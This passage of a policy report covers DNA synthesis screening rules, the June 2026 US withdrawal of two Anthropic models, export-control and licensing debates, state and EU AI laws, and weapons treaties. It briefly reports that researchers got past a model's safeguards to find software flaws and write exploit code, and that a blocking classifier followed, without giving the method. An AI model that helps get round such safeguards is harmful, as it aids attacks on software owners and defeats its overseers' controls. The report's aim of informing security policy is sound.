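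The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal research money. They account for an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens. Officials hope that suppliers will screen all their customers once they have to screen some, but they are not required to. A future president could also withdraw the policy.

Congress could close this gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House has its own bill. NTI, a non-profit security organisation, wants Congress to merge the two into one law covering every supplier, whoever the buyer is. Congress had passed neither bill when NTI wrote in mid-November, and both will lapse unless they are enacted before the current Congress ends in January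 2027.

Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the appeal, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Some of the signatories stand to benefit, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Manufacturers that already screen would no longer lose business to rivals that save money by not screening, and AI companies would gain a safeguard that somebody else pays for.

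In the United Kingdom, screening is based on guidance the government published in October 2024. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it applies to all users and providers, including resellers and makers of DNA-printing machines. Providers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. The British guidance therefore covers private buyers whom the American policy doesn't, but it doesn't carry the same penalties.

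The European Union has no common rule on screening DNA orders. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, citing "divergent or absent national rules" on screening as one reason for acting, in the text published by the Council of the EU. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported that health ministers first debated the proposal in June 2026. The Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*, so both must agree before it becomes law. Until then, a European company's screening obligations depend on where it is based.

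Many other countries have no explicit rules. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that an international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but the standard doesn't require any government to adopt it.

### Costs and missing providers

The direct cost of customer checks looks small. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order, so a university that placed 1,000 a year would pay £950 more if its suppliers passed on the whole cost. But the paper also calls cost a major barrier to wider screening. The amount matters more to a supplier with thin margins, especially when a competitor doesn't pay it.

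For scientists, delay is probably the larger burden. A laboratory that studies ordinary plants may never notice the screening, while one that works on dangerous viruses will repeatedly have to explain its orders. Established institutions can easily prove a legitimate purpose, but a new company or a scientist at a little-known university may find it harder. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the American policy to make misuse harder but also to create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

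These burdens seem acceptable for flagged orders, given the possible harm. They would be harder to justify if the software flagged many harmless orders, so its accuracy matters to honest customers as well as security officials.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, while legitimate buyers keep cheap and easy access.

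Coverage of 80 per cent would give 80 per cent protection only if attackers chose a supplier at random, and a determined attacker would look for one that doesn't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. That would help for a while, but closing the gaps would be better than hiding them, which is the main argument for a law that covers every supplier.

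### Checks on equipment, services and materials

Some laboratories print DNA on a benchtop machine instead of ordering it. Earlier US guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarises, only recommended that manufacturers build in screening and check their customers. Under the 2026 policy, new machines must block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rule doesn't cover machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace those machines but doesn't require this.

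Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers, may be better able than DNA suppliers to recognise a harmful purpose, because a series of experiments reveals more about a project than a single sequence does.

Chemical suppliers that screen orders would have to predict any new molecule's toxicity from its structure, much as DNA companies must do for redesigned proteins.

The National Academies' recommendation to find alternatives to radioactive sources offers more protection against theft than a checkpoint can, because replacing a source with an X-ray machine removes the radioactive material that a thief could steal.

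Border checks offer another chance to intercept dangerous material. Detectors can pick up many radioactive materials at a distance, but a tube containing a pathogen looks much like any other tube. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, points out that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

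### Why one safeguard is not enough

*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building several layers of defence before AI-enabled biological weapons are clearly within reach. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) adds layers beyond prevention, for detecting an outbreak, finding out who caused it and recovering from it.

Suppose an AI classifier, a DNA check and a customer check each stop 80 per cent of the attempts that reach them. If their failures are independent, only 8 attempts in 1,000 get past all three. But if 100 of the 1,000 come from state laboratories that run their own models and make their own DNA, those 100 avoid all three checks. About 107 attempts then get through, and adding a fourth check of the same kind would barely change the total.

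DNA screening is therefore most useful against people with few resources, who have to buy DNA they can't make themselves. It complements controls on AI models because it still applies to a novice who has downloaded an unrestricted model. It is much less useful against trained scientists like those in Anthropic's biological cases, who would probably pass a customer check.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These don't prevent an attack, but they help in an outbreak whether it comes from a novice, a state laboratory, an accident or nature.

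## Laws, treaties and government testing

The American policy on DNA screening applies to scientists and their suppliers, not to AI developers. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 19 days, but its concern was hacking. Binding rules in California and the European Union cover CBRN weapons, but they mostly require companies to assess and report risks. The treaties ban some of the weapons outright, but governments wrote them decades before chatbots could give technical help.

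### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers.

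The order does not mention CBRN weapons. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the framework, although CAISI and the Energy Department could still test it under other arrangements.

According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the order hours before it was due to start, after technology leaders objected. The version Trump signed 12 days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Some critics had feared that voluntary review would become a licensing system, in which a company needs permission to release a model. The order states that its section on new models does not authorise such a system.

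Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

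The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers no advantage over tools already available. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

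The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

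### Whether access is an export

Export controls normally restrict sending goods, software or technical information abroad. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

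For users inside the United States, the government relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a Russian colleague in the same office, the law can treat this as an export to Russia. But this applies only if the engineer releases the technology itself. Someone who chats with Fable 5 sees its answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

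The department's best reply would probably be that access to a model starts to resemble release if a rival can copy the model by distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the rules already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it. This objection is persuasive for someone who asks a few questions a day and less so for an organised group that asks millions, but a narrower order could have targeted such groups.

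The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to rule on the challenge.

An order like this also works only while the developer controls the model. American export rules generally exempt published software. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

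### Licensing in practice

In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the new arrangements were a "de facto" licensing system, an argument Conner had made earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that a company can hardly treat such a request as optional when it has just seen a rival lose its best model.

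The Center for American Progress usually opposes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation shares its criticism. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as making approval mandatory in practice.

Just Security, by contrast, argues that the president could not have created mandatory licensing without a new law or some existing authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This legal point is compatible with Conner's argument, which is about how companies behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied, so neither case shows what happens to a developer that refuses.

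"Licensing" fairly describes the effect on those two companies. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal, whereas officials finished this framework in August and have kept it secret. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who may read it. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials would hold back a model for helping with biological weapons, or only for being good at hacking.

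Congress could replace this with something clearer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic supports such a power if a law sets out a transparent and fair process. The Center for American Progress wants restrictions to be temporary, public and open to court review. However, the Senate draft would override state AI laws, which contain the most specific American rules on AI and CBRN weapons.

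### Rules that name these weapons

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

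The large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

The California definition has its own baseline for uplift. A developer need not count information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of general AI model behind a chatbot). An answer that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot therefore still counts. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this prevents a new model from looking less dangerous because other chatbots already provide the same information.

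SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could loosen a threshold just before a launch, as Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of doing with CB-2, without breaking this rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, including through CBRN weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York will still be stricter in some ways, since companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

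The European Union's AI Act applies more widely than California's law. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

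Most of the detail on weapons is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. All signatories to the code's safety chapter must assess four listed risks, one of which is CBRN. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused but still has to obey the Act.

The code covers models that make these weapons easier to obtain and models that increase the damage an attacker can do. It therefore covers the risk from novices and from capable actors, who Bajema and Zarka say can do more with AI. It also covers accidents, which matters for research like the avian influenza project in Anthropic's report.

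China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. It warns that models learn basic weapons theory from their training data and, combined with search tools, could help terrorists design or use such weapons. The first version (2024) advised developers to exclude sensitive data on these subjects from training, an approach that O'Brien and colleagues later tested.

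The Chinese framework is guidance and carries no penalties. CAISI found that Chinese models answered more sensitive biology questions than American ones, which suggests that the guidance has not yet made Chinese developers especially strict.

Only the Chinese list mentions missiles. California's weapons clause would not cover the cell in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software unless the missiles were meant to carry a CBRN warhead. California's clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it probably would not cover a hacker who directed a model to break into a satellite's control system. The European code's category for cyberattacks does not have this limit.

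### Who tests models for governments

A requirement that companies assess their own models is much stronger if outsiders can check the results. In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, the Energy Department handles nuclear and radiological questions through the NNSA, and the NSA sets the new hacking threshold. Britain's AISI also depends on companies' cooperation. The European Commission has a stronger legal position because it can demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses.

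These bodies publish much less than they learn. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that included results on biological tasks. Since then, CAISI's most detailed public assessments have covered Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. AISI has reported broad trends in biology and chemistry without identifying each model.

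The public can therefore read more about the American government's view of GLM-5.2 than about its view of Mythos 5. This is partly because anyone can download GLM-5.2, while a company that shares an unreleased model expects confidentiality. Detailed biological results could also show an attacker which model to use. But an overall rating for each leading model would reveal little that isn't already in its system card.

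The American framework could also affect testing abroad. Conner asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June. If the 30-day period were for American officials only, AISI might see the next model too late to influence its release.

### What the treaties cover

Arms control treaties bind governments, which then make laws for companies and individuals. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins without a peaceful purpose. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, points out that the convention has 189 members but no independent inspectors. Governments have resisted adding inspectors partly because inspections might expose drug and biotechnology companies' commercial secrets.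 Egypt, Israel and Syria are among the countries that have not joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stronger than the Biological Weapons Convention because the OPCW can inspect sites and oversee the destruction of stocks. Prior argues that AI makes the lack of inspectors for biological weapons a more urgent problem. The argument is good where state programmes are concerned, since they need buildings and staff that an inspector could visit. But inspectors would do little about a novice with a laptop, and only national laws and police can deal with that threat.

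In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Software could compare scientific papers, purchases and satellite images with what a country declares. But it would still have to infer a laboratory's purpose, which Anthropic couldn't do reliably even when it could read scientists' conversations.

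The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars the five recognised nuclear powers from helping other states get nuclear weapons and requires members without such weapons to accept international inspections of their nuclear material. These inspections suit nuclear weapons because the main obstacle to building one is getting the material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

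No treaty specifically bans states from having radiological weapons, but a 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires its members to make it a crime for individuals to possess or use radioactive material with intent to kill or cause serious damage. Radiological weapons are therefore the CBRN class with the weakest international ban, and they are also the class in which Amazon's model gave novices the most help.

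The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. It does not ban missiles that pass through space, conventional weapons aimed at satellites, or hacking. The Yemeni cell's planned ballistic missile would not have broken this rule, and the Viasat attack did not break it.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, deals with terrorists and other groups that treaties between states mostly do not cover. It binds every UN member, including those that have not joined those treaties. States must outlaw attempts by such groups to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, outlaw helping them, and control related materials, equipment and technology. The resolution covers missiles only if they are specially designed to carry such weapons, and it does not cover radiological weapons.

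The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 and is an understanding among 35 countries about what to export, not a treaty. Its strictest limits apply to complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It also covers software and technical help. Each member enforces the guidelines through its own export laws. China is not a member but says it follows similar rules.

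### Where AI help falls between them

Most of these rules are written for people who help knowingly. Both weapons conventions forbid governments to assist with a banned programme, and American criminal law punishes people who knowingly assist with biological or chemical weapons. When a model answers a disguised question, the user may know its purpose, but the company usually doesn't. Prosecuting the company's staff for each such answer would be unreasonable, but without that liability, the law provides little guidance on how carefully they should have tried to prevent it.

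Export law might fill this gap, because exporting controlled technology can be illegal even if the exporter has no hostile aim. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a model's individual answers could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop controlled items. This theory could cover guidance software for a long-range missile, for example, and the AI company plainly releases each answer to the user.

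Export controls are hard to apply to chatbots because of the scale involved. An exporter of missile parts can examine every shipment, but a chatbot may produce millions of answers a day, often for people whose nationality the company can't verify. If one answer in ten million contained controlled information, a company that gave 500 million answers a day would commit 50 possible violations daily. It could avoid them all only by checking every answer perfectly or closing the service. A workable rule would have to depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions, which is closer to the Senate's proposed duty of care than to a traditional export licence.

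In the Yemeni case, which rules are relevant can depend on facts the company lacks. A UN arms embargo requires states to prevent military technical assistance to the Houthis. The embargo would be relevant if the cell belonged to the Houthis, but Anthropic has not publicly identified its members. Resolution 1540 would be relevant if the missiles were for chemical or biological warheads, but nothing published suggests that they were.

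The gap is different for the biological cases, because no treaty rule would require anyone to report risky research with a plausible medical aim, even if AI greatly sped it up.

### The September summit

Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's report. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, does not mention biological weapons. It does include both presidents' statement that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

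Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

If a developer discovered the theft of a model with strong biological abilities, a quick warning through the incident channel could still help the other country prepare. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said only that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government could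 decide that an embarrassing incident wasn't serious enough to report.

### Whether an agreement is realistic

On the day of the summit, Nathan Paxton argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* that Trump and Xi should start addressing AI and biological weapons at once. His argument is mainly about how governments see each other. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so it isn't obvious that a state would want them. A state's interest in them depends on its wider aims and on what it thinks its rivals intend. Leaders can infer little about intent from dual-use tools, so they have to rely on suspicion.

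Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst of one another and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Prominent Americans want to keep China from sharing in the gains from AI, and some also warn that the technology could end humanity. Chinese leaders could take this as a threat and grow more suspicious of what the United States might do with biology. Each side's defensive steps would then alarm the other, even if AI never made biological weapons more practical.

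This is speculative, because Paxton offers no evidence that China has changed its biological policy in response to American AI. But there is a precedent from the Cold War. The Soviet defector Ken Alibek recalled that his colleagues did not believe the United States had really given up its biological weapons in 1969. Public accusations based on anonymous cases, such as Weber's about the scientists in Anthropic's report, could feed similar suspicion.

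Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, describes calls for an international agreement on AI as "disconnected from reality". An agreement would require a shared sense of danger, a shared belief that governments must act, and a small group of participants. The Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders that sense of danger about nuclear weapons, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. Lewis also thinks China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress, since in conventional arms talks it used to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

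Checking compliance would be hard as well. Earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow biological agents. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan based on satellite images and soil samples. The American suspicion concerned an ingredient of a nerve agent, although Lewis describes the bombing as a mistake about biological weapons. The example still shows how badly a government can misjudge a factory from a distance.

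Lewis is less convincing on the history of biological weapons. He writes that people have used them only in two small attacks, which overlooks the anthrax letters of 2001 and the Japanese army's use of plague in China during the Second World War. He is right that AI doesn't remove the practical difficulty of using such weapons or the danger to the attacker, but those problems have not always deterred people.

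The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Lewis is mostly discussing a formal agreement with verifiable limits, while Paxton wants leaders to begin work that might reduce suspicion. Talks could also help create Lewis's first condition, a shared sense of danger. Brookings' *From Geneva* describes a long-running unofficial dialogue in which participants shared a concern about AI-enabled biological risks. Lewis wrote in August that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, but its government has since at least agreed to official talks.

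Lewis is probably right that a verified ban on dangerous AI help is out of reach for now, but a narrower understanding is more plausible. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither side can inspect the other's command systems. The two governments could similarly agree to have their leading developers test models for biological misuse before release, and to warn each other if a dangerous model escapes their control. Even without inspections, each could partly check compliance by testing the other's open-weight models, as CAISI already does with China's.
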